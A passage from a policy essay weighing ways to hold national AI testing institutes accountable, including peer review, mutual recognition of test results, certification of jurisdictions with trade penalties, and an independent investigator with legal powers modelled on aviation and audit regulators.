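At present, a severe report would bring an institute little more than embarrassment. An institute expelled from the network would lose access to useful meetings, but no buyer or law requires membership. Peer evaluation might still help an institute that wants to improve, as the IAEA's advice helped Japan's new nuclear regulator in 2016, but an institute whose government prefers favorable findings could ignore the evaluation.

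Membership in the network would be worth more if members accepted one another's tests. A company could have a model tested once instead of in ten countries, and an institute whose tests were no longer accepted would lose work and influence. But the company would then want to choose the tester. Unless the network assigned one, the least demanding institute might attract the most models, and its peers would have to accept results they did not believe.

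*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed much heavier consequences. An international organisation would set minimum standards for supervising AI and certify jurisdictions, not companies, that met them. Participating states could refuse imports produced using AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop exporting specialised chips to it. The plan draws on existing systems in aviation, shipping and finance, including FATF, whose grey list has force because banks and governments elsewhere act on it.

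Certification would cover more than the quality of an institute's tests. A country might have excellent testers but no power to act on their findings, so evaluators would have to examine its laws and how it applies them, as the anti-money-laundering assessors do.

The largest AI powers would be hard to discipline in this way. Many of the leading companies are American, and few governments would refuse American AI because the US institute had received a poor report. China does not belong to the network. The American and British institutes can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, and in July 2026 AISI reported that a joint evaluation had found one of them, Kimi K3, behind the leading closed American models in cyber skills. But the evaluation did not show them how China tests its own models, and no Chinese tester can examine theirs as a member of the network. If the network penalised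 non-members before inviting them to join, China would have good reason to see certification as a trade barrier.

### An investigator with legal powers

The alternative is to put an independent investigator above the testers. Some critics of invited investigations want an equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents and can demand evidence whether or not an airline consents. Such a body could examine an accident at an AI institute or a company, question staff and publish its conclusions. It would not need to negotiate the scope of its review with AISI or ask Anthropic for more time.

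The overseers of American audit firms depended on the firms' money until Congress created an inspector with its own powers and income. The judge who led the Grenfell inquiry could also compel evidence, which visiting peer evaluators cannot do.

Legal powers would also reduce the institutes' dependence on companies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. A tester backed by such powers can publish a severe result without fearing that it will lose access to future models. It may get less voluntary help from the companies' engineers, and it will need enough skilled staff to understand the information it demands.

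An investigator would help less with faults that had not yet caused an accident. Nobody would have called one in to AISI in June 2026. Regular inspections could find such faults, but experienced evaluators are scarce, and many work for the institutes and companies that need inspecting. A statutory body would probably have to borrow some of them, with rules to stop them from inspecting their recent employers.

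It would also need independence from the government whose institute it inspected. AISI's parent department wants people to trust and adopt AI, and linked the network's work to jobs and new business when it announced the name change. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position when foreign reviewers called it effectively independent, although AISI tests models rather than licensing them. A British parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office could question AISI's position with more authority than visiting colleagues, whose own institutes have similar arrangements.

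No country could have investigated the July test alone. The tester was in Britain, the companies that made the two models were in California, and the agents acted on a platform used worldwide. A British inspector could have seized AISI's records but would have needed American cooperation to question Anthropic's engineers. In aviation, a treaty solves this problem by having the country where an aircraft crashes lead the inquiry and letting the countries that designed and built it send their own experts.
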